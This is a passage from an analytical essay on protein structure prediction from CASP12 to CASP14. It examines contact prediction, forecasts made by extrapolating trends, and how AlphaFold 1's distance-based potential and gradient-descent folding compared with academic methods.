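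One possible reason is that the contacts were bunched together. Neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart along the chain, so residues 20 and 95 could be as much as 75 × 3.8 = 285 Å apart. If we learn that they touch, we know they are within 8 Å, so residues 21 and 94 can be at most 8 + 3.8 + 3.8 = 15.6 Å apart. Predicting that 21 and 94 also touch adds little, while a contact in another part of the protein could rule out many more shapes.

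The assessors based the entropy score on this idea. It measures how much the correct contacts narrow the range of distances possible for each pair of residues, calculated as the drop in the average logarithm of those ranges. Two methods predicted contacts for T0866 with the same precision, 94%. One spread them over the whole contact map and scored 19.1, while the other bunched them in three areas and scored 14.1. L/5 precision, the field's main measure of progress, does not account for how the contacts are spread.

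The modelling procedure also affected the results. The assessors built 1,000 models per contact list, a small fraction of what Robetta used, and skipped Rosetta's detailed final stage. They also penalised every contact that a model missed, so false contacts could distort the model, and they acknowledged that this may have outweighed the benefit of the correct ones. *Combining Evolutionary Information and an Iterative Sampling Strategy* (Braun, Koehler Leman and Lange, 2015) had already shown that a version of Rosetta that recombines its models searches better than the standard version and is less affected by false contacts.

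*Protein structure prediction using Rosetta in CASP12* (Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues, 2017) reports a GDT_TS of 80 for the Baker group's entry for T0866, while 97% of the models from automatic servers scored below 50. The group's template was a model it had built from coevolution before the contest, one of 614 in its metagenome study. That model agreed with most of the predicted contacts. The closest known structure did not, because one pair of strands was flipped. Coevolution had therefore supplied enough information for a good model of T0866, but the assessors' simple procedure had failed to extract it.

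### Other ways to lose good contacts

Across their own targets, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.49 between the precision of the top L/5 long-range contact predictions and the TM-score of QUARK's best model, so precision accounted for about a quarter of the variation in model quality.

For T0918-D4, 76% of the top L/5 long-range contacts were correct, but the model had a TM-score of 0.34. The target has two compact halves, and the contact predictor found no contacts between them, so QUARK could not determine how they fitted together. Contacts were also missing for three pairs of strands in the second half. For T0868, precision was 65%, but QUARK used only three long-range contacts because it discarded any below a confidence cutoff.

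The Baker group's largest losses came from dividing long chains into domains incorrectly. This happened in all five cases where its model scored more than 20 points below the best from another group's server. The group did much better with T0886, where a researcher looked at the predicted contact map and saw that one domain was made of two separate stretches of chain. The resulting model scored 71. The group's own server, which had not made full use of the same kind of coevolution data, scored 23, and the next-best server scored 29.

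### Why the leading groups did not use deep networks

The Baker and Zhang groups usually led in structure prediction, but neither had the best contacts at CASP12. In the assessors' main ranking of 32 methods, the Zhang group's contact predictions came 18th, and the Baker group's two entries came 25th and 26th. The Baker group still used GREMLIN, which has no neural network. The Zhang group combined eight existing programs, including MetaPSICOV, with a simple statistical classifier and a neural network. AlQuraishi's remark that the best group made little use of deep learning could describe either group.

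Timing is the simplest explanation, since Xu's group posted its preprint after the contest closed. The Baker group also needed a network less than others did, because GREMLIN works well on large families and the group had collected metagenomic sequences to enlarge small ones. After CASP11, the group concluded that its worst errors came from dividing chains wrongly and from poor local fragments, and it spent the next two years on those two problems.

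The Baker group had probably modelled its proteins with much less accurate contacts than it could have obtained a few months later. *DESTINI* compares several programs on 66 CASP12 domains, and for the top L/2 medium- and long-range contacts, GREMLIN's precision was 42.8% and RaptorX-Contact's was 62.3%. These figures come from later runs, and the Baker group's larger alignments may have narrowed the difference.

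### Were larger gains still to come?

In late 2017, Schaarschmidt and colleagues wrote that using contacts well in structure prediction was still the main challenge, and that it was not yet clear how much the more precise contacts would improve models. A sceptic could have pointed out that contact prediction had been improving for two contests, yet most hard targets still had no good model from any single group. Much of the improvement at CASP12 also came from targets with unusually large protein families, and the next contest might have had fewer such targets.

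The causes of the failures matter more than their number, because most were specific and fixable: bunched contacts, a badly chosen cutoff, a wrongly divided chain, or too little searching. The good models of T0806 and T0866 came from groups that avoided these problems. If the best groups had regularly built bad models from perfect contacts, there would have been good reason to doubt that contacts determine a fold.

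The best contacts and the best modelling programs also came from different groups. A forecaster who had read Wang and colleagues' paper in 2017 could expect the modelling groups to adopt deep networks before CASP13 and so produce more correct folds, even without another new idea. The gap between contacts and structures was therefore more a reason to expect gains than to doubt them.

The same evidence gave much less reason to expect near-experimental accuracy. When Zhang's group ran its server on 38 easier targets with and without predicted contacts, the average TM-score was 0.70 both times. Contacts could make up for a missing template but added nothing to a good one, and template-based models still rarely matched experimental structures.

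The 2.1 Å model of T0806 was the best reason to hope for more accurate structures. It relied on a large protein family, a great deal of computing and Rosetta's detailed energy function, which estimates how well the atoms of a model fit together. At CASP12, the Baker group refined models that were already close to the right structure, using the same energy function followed by simulations of atomic motion. The improvements were consistent but small. A forecaster relying on these results would have predicted many more correct folds in 2018, then slow progress on the details.

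## What the trend lines predicted for 2018 and 2020

A forecaster in 2017 could have made a numerical forecast for CASP13 by extending the trend in results up to CASP12. A forecaster in December 2018 could have done the same for CASP14, already knowing that DeepMind had entered and won CASP13. Both forecasts would have depended on the measure used, the contest chosen as the starting point and how the forecaster extended the curve.

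### Contact precision from 2017

The best long-range L/5 precision in free modelling was 21% at CASP10, 27% at CASP11 and 47% at CASP12. The average gain per contest was (47 − 21) / 2 = 13 points, and adding it to the CASP12 result gives a forecast of 60% for 2018. Someone who thought only the latest gain reflected the new methods would have added 20 points instead and forecast 67%.

Adding points ignores the fact that precision cannot exceed 100%. A common remedy is to use odds, the share of correct contacts divided by the share of wrong ones. The odds rose by a factor of 2.4, from 27/73 = 0.37 at CASP11 to 47/53 = 0.89 at CASP12. Another rise by the same factor gives odds of 2.13, or a precision of 2.13 / 3.13 = 68%. This method extends a straight line on a log-odds scale, so the predicted precision levels off as it nears 100% and never exceeds it.

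According to CASP, the best group at CASP13 reached 70%, a gain of 23 points. All three forecasts were too low, but two missed by only two or three points.

| Rule applied to CASP10–CASP12 | Forecast for 2018 | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in points | 60% | 10 |
| Last gain in points | 67% | 3 |
| Last gain in log-odds | 68% | 2 |

A rule of constant proportional growth fits the 2018 result even better, but only by luck. Precision grew by a factor of about 1.5 per contest from CASP10 to CASP12, and another such rise gives 70% for 2018, which matches the actual result. The same rule gives an impossible 105% for 2020.

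The forecast depended more on the starting year than on the choice of curve. Starting in 2006, at the roughly 20% typical of the years before CASP11, would have given an average gain of only 5.4 points per contest over the next five contests and a forecast of 52% for 2018. But the methods behind the recent gains did not exist in 2006, which was a good reason to start later.

A well-informed reader could also have adjusted the forecast to 52% by counting only the 5 points that Buchan and Jones credited to better methods and excluding the gains from easier targets and larger databases. But 52% would have looked too low, because Xu's group had already reached 59% on the CASP12 targets with the finished version of its network.

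Database growth also continued to help, so the forecast should have included it. AlQuraishi noted in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that even coevolution methods unchanged since CASP12 did better in 2018, which he attributed to the larger number of available sequences.

Three data points are too few to estimate the forecast's error well. The two gains were 6 and 20 points. If we treat them as random draws from a normal distribution, the forecast of 60% has an 80% prediction interval of 23% to 97%. Only knowing why precision was rising could justify a narrower range, and the papers published by 2017 explained that well. The gradualist case therefore passes its 2018 test on contact prediction.

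### The best group's models from 2017

Predicted contacts are only an input to a protein model, so forecasting the accuracy of the models themselves is a harder test. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, an annual survey from Stanford University, charts the median GDT_TS of the best team in free modelling at each contest from 2006 to 2020. The chart comes from DeepMind's announcement of AlphaFold 2 and uses the best of each team's five models for each target.

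Neither publication printed values for most of the bars, so Our World in Data (2022), which republishes the series, read them off the chart with a digitising tool. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives figures of around 40 for 2016, under 60 for 2018 and 87.0 for 2020.

A 2017 forecast from this series would have depended almost entirely on the starting year. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes a near standstill from CASP5 in 2002 until CASP12. A line through the whole period is almost flat and gives a forecast of about 40 for 2018, so nearly all of AlphaFold 1's gain would have been a surprise.

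AlQuraishi compared mean scores and found that AlphaFold 1's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain from CASP10 to CASP12. The AI Index figures show a gain of just under 20 points for AlphaFold 1. Dividing that by 1.8 gives an expected gain of 10 or 11 points, and so a forecast of about 50 for 2018. This forecast is rough because AlQuraishi's ratio is based on means, while the AI Index figures are medians.

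AlphaFold 1's score at CASP13 would not have surprised a reader who extrapolated from the gain between CASP11 and CASP12. AlQuraishi wrote that this gain was about as large in absolute terms as DeepMind's, although it produced few headlines. Adding the same gain to the CASP12 score gives a forecast of just under 60, which is what AlphaFold 1 scored.

| Contests used | Expected gain | Forecast for 2018 | AlphaFold 1's gain relative to forecast |
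|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7–CASP12 | Close to zero | About 40 | Many times larger |
| CASP10–CASP12 | 10 or 11 points | About 50 | 1.8 times |
| CASP11–CASP12 | Just under 20 points | Just under 60 | About equal |

The last two rows differ because CASP11, whose targets happened to have shallow alignments, brought only a small gain. Averaging that gain with the large one at CASP12 roughly halves the expected progress. AlQuraishi's figure of 1.8 therefore depends heavily on how we treat CASP11.

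I would not conclude that the last row is the right one.

A reader in 2017 could not have known whether CASP12 marked a new rate of progress or a single burst. The runner-up's gain at CASP13 was only average, which suggests a burst. Without DeepMind, the forecast in the middle row would have been accurate.

The forecast also depends on the choice of score. AlQuraishi repeated the exercise with GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS that halves the distance cutoffs to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. For example, a model with 12% of its residues within 0.5 Å of their correct positions, 30% within 1 Å, 50% within 2 Å, 70% within 4 Å and 90% within 8 Å would score 60 on GDT_TS but only 40.5 on GDT_HA. On GDT_HA the trend was still good but much further from a solution, so a reader interested in fine detail would have forecast a later date from the same models.

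### Free modelling from December 2018

After CASP13, a forecaster could extrapolate from the organisers' average score for the best model from any group for each free-modelling target. This average rose 12.8 points, from 52.9 at CASP12 to 65.7 at CASP13, and the same gain again would give 78.5 in 2020. Extrapolating in log-odds would give a slightly lower score. The odds rose from 52.9/47.1 = 1.12 to 65.7/34.3 = 1.92, a factor of 1.71, and another rise by that factor would give odds of 3.27, or a score of 76.6.

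The closest published comparison for CASP14 is the organisers' trend line of the best models' GDT_TS against target difficulty. In the CASP14 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the line falls from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. The forecasts of 77 to 79 were therefore about six to eight points too low for the hardest targets.

The actual gain, from 65.7 to about 85, was 1.5 times the expected 12.8 points. That is a smaller miss than the reaction to AlphaFold 2 would suggest, and a smaller ratio than AlQuraishi's 1.8 for AlphaFold 1. But the two ratios have different baselines. The 2020 forecast was based on the field repeating a gain to which DeepMind had contributed, while the 2018 forecast was based only on ordinary academic progress.

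In 2018, AlQuraishi gave a reason not to expect a repeat, writing that "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". On this view, the best group's score in the AI Index series should have returned to rising about 10 points per contest, from just under 60 to about 70. AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0, a gain of at least 27 points.

A difference of six to eight GDT_TS points can still matter in practice. Kryshtafovych and colleagues equate a score of 80 with an average error of about 2.5 Å and a score of 90 with about 1.5 Å. By that conversion, the forecast models would have had errors of a little over 2.5 Å, compared with about 2 Å at the hard end of the CASP14 line.

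One CASP14 target gives an idea of what models at the forecast level could do. Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data for T1100, a receptor from a heat-loving microbe, but had failed for almost a decade to solve its structure. They solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's model, which had a GDT_TS of around 80. The next-best models, at around 55, were too inaccurate to help. This is a single case, but it suggests that someone who trusted the trend in 2018 would have expected models close to a useful threshold by 2020.

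### Contacts stopped improving while models did not

The same method gave a very different result for contacts, where its forecasts for 2020 were 16 to 23 percentage points too high. Repeating the last gain in precision, from 47% to 70%, gives 93%. Repeating the average gain since CASP10 gives 86%, as does repeating the last gain in log-odds. But CASP found no noticeable increase in precision between 2018 and 2020.

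Contact precision was a good guide to the 2018 results but a poor one to the 2020 results, because AlphaFold 2's accuracy did not come from a better list of top-ranked contacts.

The next table extrapolates five measures to 2020 by repeating each one's last gain in points. It shows how much the choice of measure alone can change the size of the surprise that year.

| Measure | CASP12 | CASP13 | Forecast for CASP14 | CASP14 | Miss |
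|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, hardest targets | About 40 | Over 60 | Over 80 | About 85 | Less than 5 too low |
| Best models, free-modelling mean | 52.9 | 65.7 | 78.5 | About 85 | About 6 too low |
| Best group, free-modelling median | About 40 | Under 60 | Under 80 | 87.0 | At least 7 too low |
| Best group, median over all targets | About 60 | About 66 | About 72 | 92.4 | About 20 too low |
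| Best contact precision | 47% | 70% | 93% | About 70% | 23 too high |

The first row uses the approximate values that Lupas and colleagues read from the organisers' trend lines. The fourth row uses Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, which puts the overall median at 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002. The median stayed near 60 until AlphaFold 1 raised the winning score by more than 10%, which implies a score of at least 66.

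A gradualist could cite the first row and Yudkowsky the fourth, and both numbers would be accurate. The rows differ partly because the fourth includes targets with good templates. Progress on those had been slow for a decade, so any trend line through them rose slowly. But an attentive reader could have noticed a change even in those targets. According to CASP, the accuracy of template-based models improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the ten years before, and the improvement continued at CASP13.

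Taking the best model from any group also overstates how useful the earlier contests' predictions were, because nobody can tell which of dozens of groups' models is best before seeing the experimental structure. At CASP12, the best models averaged 52.9, while the best single group had a median of about 40. By CASP14 this gap had practically disappeared, because AlphaFold 2 had made almost all the best models. A biologist relying on one method therefore gained much more than the first two rows suggest.

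In 2017, people in the field already followed contact precision and the organisers' trend lines. DeepMind published its chart of best-group medians only after AlphaFold 2 had won, although anyone could have calculated the earlier values from CASP's public results. On the older measures, extrapolation came fairly close for models in 2020 but was far off for contacts.

### The ceiling and the changing targets

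The shape of the curve made little difference to forecasts one contest ahead, but a great deal to forecasts further out. Before CASP14, the organisers' trend lines reached about 90 at the easy end of the scale, a score the organisers took as the approximate practical limit. The table extends the free-modelling averages of 52.9 and 65.7 in three ways.

| Curve | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
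| Straight line | 78.5 | 91.3 | 104.1 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 100 | 76.6 | 84.8 | 90.5 |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 90 | 75.3 | 81.6 | 85.4 |

The straight line reaches an impossible score by 2024, so the trend had to flatten at some point. The three curves are within about three points of one another for 2020, but the straight line reaches 85, the level of the CASP14 line on hard targets, between 2020 and 2022. The middle curve reaches it in 2022 and the lowest in 2024. AlphaFold 2 was therefore between one and four years ahead of the trend.

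The assumed ceiling of 90 was too low, since the CASP14 trend line started at about 95 on easy targets.

Changes in the targets add further uncertainty. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* explains that assessors split a structure into scored units partly according to whether any group placed its segments correctly relative to one another. As groups improve at this, the units tend to get larger and more complex, which can hide some of the improvement. Targets had also grown substantially since CASP11, and neighbouring proteins that predictors could not see may have influenced the shapes of some.

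These effects would tend to make recorded progress smaller than real progress. They also strengthen the case that CASP14's result was a real jump, since the organisers judged its targets harder than those of the previous few contests. But nobody has a correction precise enough to adjust a gain of 12.8 points. And because the free-modelling series has only two contests, a moderately easy or hard set of targets could have moved the forecast by several points.

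### AlQuraishi's forecast of December 2018

AlQuraishi made the best-documented forecast before CASP14. He wrote in a post that if the trend that included AlphaFold 1 continued, the problem might count as solved in terms of gross topology "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years", with a mean GDT_TS of about 85. He also called something like a solution conceivable within about five years. But he saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs, partly because new protein structures were not appearing at an increasing rate.

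The forecast was right about the direction, but the field progressed faster than predicted. AlphaFold 2 reached a free-modelling median of 87.0 in 2020, roughly the level forecast for 2022. AlphaFold 1's free-modelling average in 2018 was somewhere around 60 to 65, and a straight line from there to 85 in 2022 passes through 72 to 75 in 2020. The forecast was therefore about 12 to 15 points too low at CASP14.

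AlQuraishi forecast slower progress than the simple extrapolation to 77–79 because he followed the best single group and spread the remaining gain over two contests. His forecast is also hard to score strictly because he made it conditional on the trend continuing and didn't say how likely that was.

He later recalled a more pessimistic forecast. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he said he had expected a median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 at CASP15 and a median error of 4 Å by 2022. The score of 85 he had written down corresponds to an error of about 2 Å by the organisers' conversion. He also recalled expecting scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 1.6 Å in 2020.

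Those expectations may well have been sincere, but he first published them after seeing the result. AlphaFold 2 came most of a decade earlier than they implied, but two years earlier than the written forecast. Part of this difference is real, because the written forecast concerned topology and the recalled one concerned fine detail. That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a score of 85 is well above what even accurate topology requires.

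When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, but before he knew the scores, his first guess was a median of around 80. He reasoned that DeepMind had again done in two years what he expected to take four. Repeating the last gain would have given a similar figure, but the actual median was 92.4, about 12 points above his guess.

### The missing public forecasts

No other dated numerical forecast of accuracy from before CASP13 or CASP14 appears to be public, on Metaculus or elsewhere. The Metaculus question about a breakthrough before 2031 was about when it would happen, not about scores at a particular contest. Another Metaculus question, about whether an Alphabet company would win CASP15, opened in December 2021, a year after AlphaFold 2's success. An essay on the site about the same contest put Alphabet's chance of winning at 40%, mainly because its author doubted that the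 company would enter. That forecast was better than the community's 90%, but both were made after the jump.

Accounts written afterwards can't replace forecasts recorded beforehand. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, said in DeepMind's announcement that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Innovation Growth Lab (2025) calls AlphaFold 2's performance "unanticipated". Neither cites a written forecast.

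The few surviving forecasts that gave dates were much more optimistic than "decades". Metaculus forecasters thought a breakthrough before 2031 was likely, and AlQuraishi thought a solution for topology was possible by about 2023. Both forecasts came after CASP13, so they may only reflect how much AlphaFold 1 had changed people's minds. No comparable record exists of what informed people expected in 2017, before DeepMind's entry was known.

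## What AlphaFold 1 added, and who was placed to build it

Extrapolating from CASP11 and CASP12 gave roughly the right score for AlphaFold 1 only if one assumed that the large gain of 2016 would repeat. Whether that assumption was reasonable depends on what DeepMind added to existing academic methods, and on whether an academic group would soon have added it anyway. DeepMind's main addition was to predict distances between residues instead of contacts, and others did this too.

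### From contacts to distances

A contact map records only whether two residues are within about 8 Å of each other, so it treats residues 4 Å apart the same as residues 7.9 Å apart, and a pair 8.1 Å apart the same as a pair at opposite ends of the protein. Predicting distances keeps this information. It also provides a richer training signal, because known structures supply a distance for every pair, while fewer than 2% of pairs are in contact.

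Distances also limit one another. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. A complete table of distances determines a protein's shape, except that the shape's mirror image has the same distances.

Pushmeet Kohli, who heads DeepMind's science division, said the company's deep-learning specialists found the choice obvious. He thought a network's output should show the uncertainty about a pair instead of reducing it to a yes or no. According to *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020), a magazine account of the project, most molecular biologists found the idea counterintuitive because contacts were what mattered to them.

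Xu's group had already suggested the idea in January 2017, and other researchers had tried predicting distances since the 1990s, with poor results. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* lists three CASP13 entrants that extended residual networks from contacts to distances: RaptorX-Contact, DMPfold and AlphaFold 1. A reader in 2017 could therefore have named the next step, but had no published result showing how much it would help.

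### Xu's preprint of November 2018

The first strong evidence came a few weeks before the CASP13 results. *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning* (Xu, 2018) kept most of the earlier contact network's design but changed its output. For each pair of residues, the new network gave a probability for each of 25 distance ranges. The first range covered everything below 4 Å, the last covered everything above 16 Å, and the rest were each 0.5 Å wide.

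Xu then turned the distributions into distance limits. His program selected the 7L pairs most likely to be within 15 Å of each other and calculated the mean m and standard deviation s of each predicted distance. It passed the limits m − s and m + s to CNS, a program that Xu's group had already used to build models from contacts. CNS built 200 models, and Xu kept the five that violated the limits least.

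Xu repeated this for five kinds of atom pair, which limited about 5,250 distances in a protein of 150 residues. For a protein of that size, Xu's group would have used 300 contacts in its 2017 experiments. With so many limits, a few wrong ones distort the predicted structure less.

The bounds discard some of what the network predicts. Suppose it gives a pair of residues a 50% chance each of being 6 Å or 12 Å apart. The mean is 9 Å and the standard deviation is 3 Å, so CNS receives limits of 6 and 12 Å. It will accept a model with the residues 9 Å apart, a distance to which the network gave zero probability.

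Even so, the results were much better than with contacts. The table shows Xu's comparison on 37 hard targets from CASP12, using the best of five models for each.

| Method | Average TM-score | Correct folds (above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, distances | 0.476 | 21 |
| Zhang group, with human input | 0.420 | 11 |
| Baker group, with human input | 0.422 | 11 |
| Xu, contacts | 0.397 | 10 |
| MetaPSICOV contacts | 0.289 | 2 |
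| CCMpred contacts | 0.235 | 0 |

Xu used only sequences and training structures from before CASP12, so the comparison with the 2016 entries is fairly even, though not blind. The new system also predicted the backbone's angles, but leaving them out lowered the TM-score by only about 0.008, so the improvement over Xu's own contact-based models came mostly from the distances. All 37 targets took about four hours on one computer with 20 processors, not counting the time to prepare the alignments.

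The predicted distances were still rough, with an average error of 4 Å among pairs predicted to be within 15 Å. A large number of approximate distances was enough to find a fold, but the average model was far from experimental accuracy.

Xu also reported blind results for the 15 CASP13 targets whose structures were public by 1 November. Xu's servers found the right fold for two of the three hardest targets, both large proteins, and no other server found the right fold for any of the three. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* reports that the "buzz" among some researchers was that Xu would win.

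They correctly expected distances to matter but misjudged who would benefit most. Xu had compared the new method only with other automatic servers, which excluded DeepMind's models because DeepMind had entered in the category that allows human involvement.

### How AlphaFold 1 worked

DeepMind's system also began with a multiple sequence alignment and a Potts model fitted by pseudolikelihood. Senior, Evans and colleagues gave the network all 484 couplings for each pair of positions, as well as their overall strength (*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, 2020). Golkov and colleagues had done much the same with 441 couplings in 2016, while Xu's network received only a summary of the couplings.

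The network had 220 residual blocks and 21 million parameters. It used dilated convolutions, whose filters skip over cells of the map. With a dilation of 8, a 3 × 3 filter combines a cell with others eight positions away. DeepMind's blocks cycled through dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so four blocks extended the reach of a prediction by a total of 15 positions in each direction, compared with four positions for four ordinary layers.

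Memory had limited Xu's group to fewer than 100 layers in 2017. DeepMind avoided this limit by training on pieces of the map, each covering 64 × 64 pairs, and joining the overlapping predictions afterwards. Because the pieces could start anywhere, one protein supplied thousands of different training examples. DeepMind also varied the data by using random halves of each alignment and adding small errors to the known atomic positions.

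For each pair of residues, the network predicted a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 Å. DeepMind converted these probabilities into a potential, a score that is low when a model agrees with the predictions:

V_distance = −Σ [ ln P(d_ij | sequence, alignment) − ln P_ref(d_ij | length) ]

Here d_ij is the distance between residues i and j in the model, and the sum covers all pairs. P is the network's prediction, which the program interpolates with a smooth curve so that the score changes gradually with distance.

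The reference state, P_ref, comes from a smaller network that is given the protein's length and which residues are glycine, but not the rest of the sequence. Subtracting it corrects for the fact that some distances are common in any protein. Suppose the main network gives a pair a probability of 0.10 of being 7 Å apart and 0.20 of being 15 Å apart. Without the correction, the scores are −ln 0.10 = 2.30 and −ln 0.20 = 1.61, so the potential favours 15 Å. If the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.20, the corrected scores are −ln(0.10/0.02) = −1.61 and −ln(0.20/0.20) = 0, so the potential favours 7 Å, which the alignment has made five times as likely as it would be for an unknown protein of that length.

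The full potential adds two terms:

V_total(φ, ψ) = V_distance + V_torsion + V_clash

V_torsion favours the backbone angles that the network predicts. V_clash, which DeepMind took from Rosetta, penalises overlapping atoms. The angles φ and ψ describe how the backbone twists at each residue, so a protein of 150 residues has about 300 of them. The program can calculate every distance in the model from these angles.

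It can also calculate how V_total would change if any angle changed slightly. Gradient descent uses this information to adjust all the angles together, repeatedly, until no small change lowers the potential. The result depends on the starting shape, so DeepMind ran the procedure 5,000 times for each chain, mostly starting from altered copies of the best structures so far. DeepMind then kept the structure with the lowest potential.

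The leading groups had relied on fragment assembly, in which a program swaps short pieces of chain in and out and mostly keeps the changes that lower the score. DeepMind began CASP13 with the same method. Evans, Jumper and colleagues report in *De novo structure prediction with deep-learning based scoring*, their summary for the contest, that gradient descent contributed models only from target T0975 onwards. The team had found midway through the contest that it worked.

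Gradient descent could also fold whole chains without first dividing them into domains. Dividing chains wrongly had caused the Baker group's largest losses at CASP12.

### What each part contributed

DeepMind tested parts of the system separately. The contact figures in the table are for the top L long-range pairs on 27 free-modelling domains from CASP12, and the TM-scores are averages over 377 test proteins.

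| Change to the system | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove alignment data from the network's input | Contact precision falls from 50.7% to 13.6% |
| Average four networks instead of using one | Contact precision rises from 50.7% to 52.3% |
| Remove the distance term | TM-score falls from about 0.64 to 0.27 |
| Merge the distance ranges until fewer than six remain | TM-score falls |
| Remove the torsion, reference or clash term | TM-score falls slightly |
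| Start from altered copies of the best structures | TM-score rises from 0.636 to 0.641 |
| Refine the final model with Rosetta | TM-score rises by 0.007 |

The contact figures come from the talk *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling* by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, and the TM-scores come from the 2020 paper.

Coevolution was indispensable, as a forecaster in 2017 would have expected. Distance information beyond contacts also improved the models. When DeepMind merged the distance ranges into a few broad ones, the same network produced worse structures. Using very fine ranges helped much less. Xu had similarly found that 52 ranges were no better than 25, though both were better than 12.

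Removing the reference state lowered accuracy only slightly in the published test, so it contributed less than early accounts suggested. In 2018 AlQuraishi wrote that it evidently had a large impact, and Evans, Jumper and colleagues wrote on a slide in *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning* that it "matters".

It is harder to say why AlphaFold 1 did better than its rivals. AlQuraishi guessed that half of its improvement came from simple ideas, such as the potential, and half from the engineering of the network. A far better network should also have predicted contacts far better, but on the 31 free-modelling domains of CASP13, DeepMind's slides show a margin of 0.0 points for the top L long-range contacts and 0.1 for the top L/2. Evans and colleagues do not define the comparison, which is apparently with the best other group. The 2020 paper does claim more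 precise contacts than the two leading contact groups, but for a different selection of targets.

I read this as evidence that much of DeepMind's lead came from how it used the network's predictions. Xu's group had contact predictions of similar quality and also predicted distances, but it reduced each distance distribution to two bounds, while DeepMind used almost the whole distribution. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have published a test in which both folding methods used the same predicted distances.

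Several parts of the folding method also had precedents. Xu had worked on potentials tailored to a single protein in 2012, and *3 = 1 + 2* lists CONFOLD, COINFOLD and SPOT-Fold as earlier programs that folded proteins without fragments. AlQuraishi adds that the habit of using a fragment-based engine was so entrenched that even DeepMind tried one first.

### How large was the lead?

AlphaFold 1 had a summed z-score of 68.3 on the free-modelling and borderline targets, compared with 48.2 for the runner-up, Zhang's group. One participant objected after the contest that z-scores favour new methods.

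The objection has a basis in how the score works. Suppose the models for a target average 40 on GDT_TS, with a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 60 gets a z-score of 2. If many groups adopt the same good method and raise the average to 50 without changing the spread, that model gets only 1. A group with an unusual method doesn't face this penalty.

A plain average of GDT_TS over 112 domains reverses the order. Zhang's group comes first with 71.7, the MULTICOM group second with 71.0, and AlphaFold 1 third with 70.5. But most of those domains had templates, which AlphaFold 1 did not use. The average therefore shows that DeepMind had not overtaken the field at everything, but it is a poor measure of performance on the hardest targets.

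On those domains, AlphaFold 1's lead does not depend on z-scores. Senior and colleagues counted the domains for which each group had a model with a TM-score of at least 0.7. AlphaFold 1 had 24 out of 43, and Zhang's group had 14. But *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, reports that AlphaFold 1 reached a GDT_TS of 70 on only 11 of the 43 and averaged 61.4. AlphaFold 1 was clearly ahead in finding folds, but its models were seldom accurate enough for biologists to rely on for detail.

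### Would Xu's distances and Zhang's engine have come close?

Zhang's group came second while still using contacts. Its strength was its folding engine, a set of programs that search for a good structure. Xu had more informative predictions but a simple way of turning them into structures. AlQuraishi argued in 2018 that the two groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1, although he called the idea highly speculative.

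There was good evidence that the engine worked well. *Improving fragment-based ab initio protein structure assembly using low-accuracy contact-map predictions* reports that the Zhang group's QUARK server had a higher average GDT_TS than any other server on 64 hard CASP13 targets. QUARK could already use distances taken from known structures, so it would not have needed a complete redesign to use distances predicted by a network. Xu's preprint ended by suggesting combining its distances with an engine of this kind, and gave Rosetta as an example.

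Later work by Xu's group strengthens the case. It used a network of 60 residual blocks to predict distances and directions between residues, and built models with PyRosetta, a version of Rosetta that researchers can control from their own code. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that this system folded the CASP13 free-modelling targets about as well as the best group at the contest. An academic group could therefore match AlphaFold 1 with a much smaller network. By then, however, the group knew how AlphaFold 1 worked and the target structures were public, so this doesn't prove that it would have matched AlphaFold 1 without that information.

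Other groups were heading the same way. In its report on CASP13, *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, the MULTICOM group listed finer distance predictions and gradient descent among its plans.

It is uncertain how close the combination would have come to AlphaFold 1. AlQuraishi thought it might add half the progress of a usual contest, which would have closed about half the gap between Zhang's result and AlphaFold 1. Using the whole distance distribution, as DeepMind did, might have closed the rest.

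Xu posted the preprint after groups had submitted their CASP13 models, so nobody outside Xu's group could have used its results in that contest. Without DeepMind, the combination would probably have appeared at CASP14, and the field would plausibly have reached AlphaFold 1's level about two years later than it did. This fits the gradualist view that competing groups are seldom far behind, and it makes Yudkowsky's claim that only DeepMind could have assembled the parts hard to defend for 2018.

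### Why DeepMind entered

DeepMind's own accounts give reasons for starting the project other than the improvement in contact prediction. If that improvement had been the reason, the decision would have been a forecast, backed with money, that better contact prediction would lead to a jump in structure prediction.

On 13 March 2016, during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis told David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, that he was sure they could now solve protein folding. Kahn traces Hassabis's interest in the problem to 2009, when he came across Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, but Hassabis dates it to the 1990s. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he says that after Go he wanted to apply AI to something really hard in science, and that the project began almost as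 soon as the team returned from Seoul.

DeepMind's slides at CASP13 gave a more practical reason, that protein folding had "clear goals and rich data". CASP provided an agreed test, and decades of experiments had provided structures to learn from. A small group at the company also found the problem during a hackathon by searching online for grand challenges in biology, according to TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50 year biology challenge* (2025), a second-hand summary of an interview.

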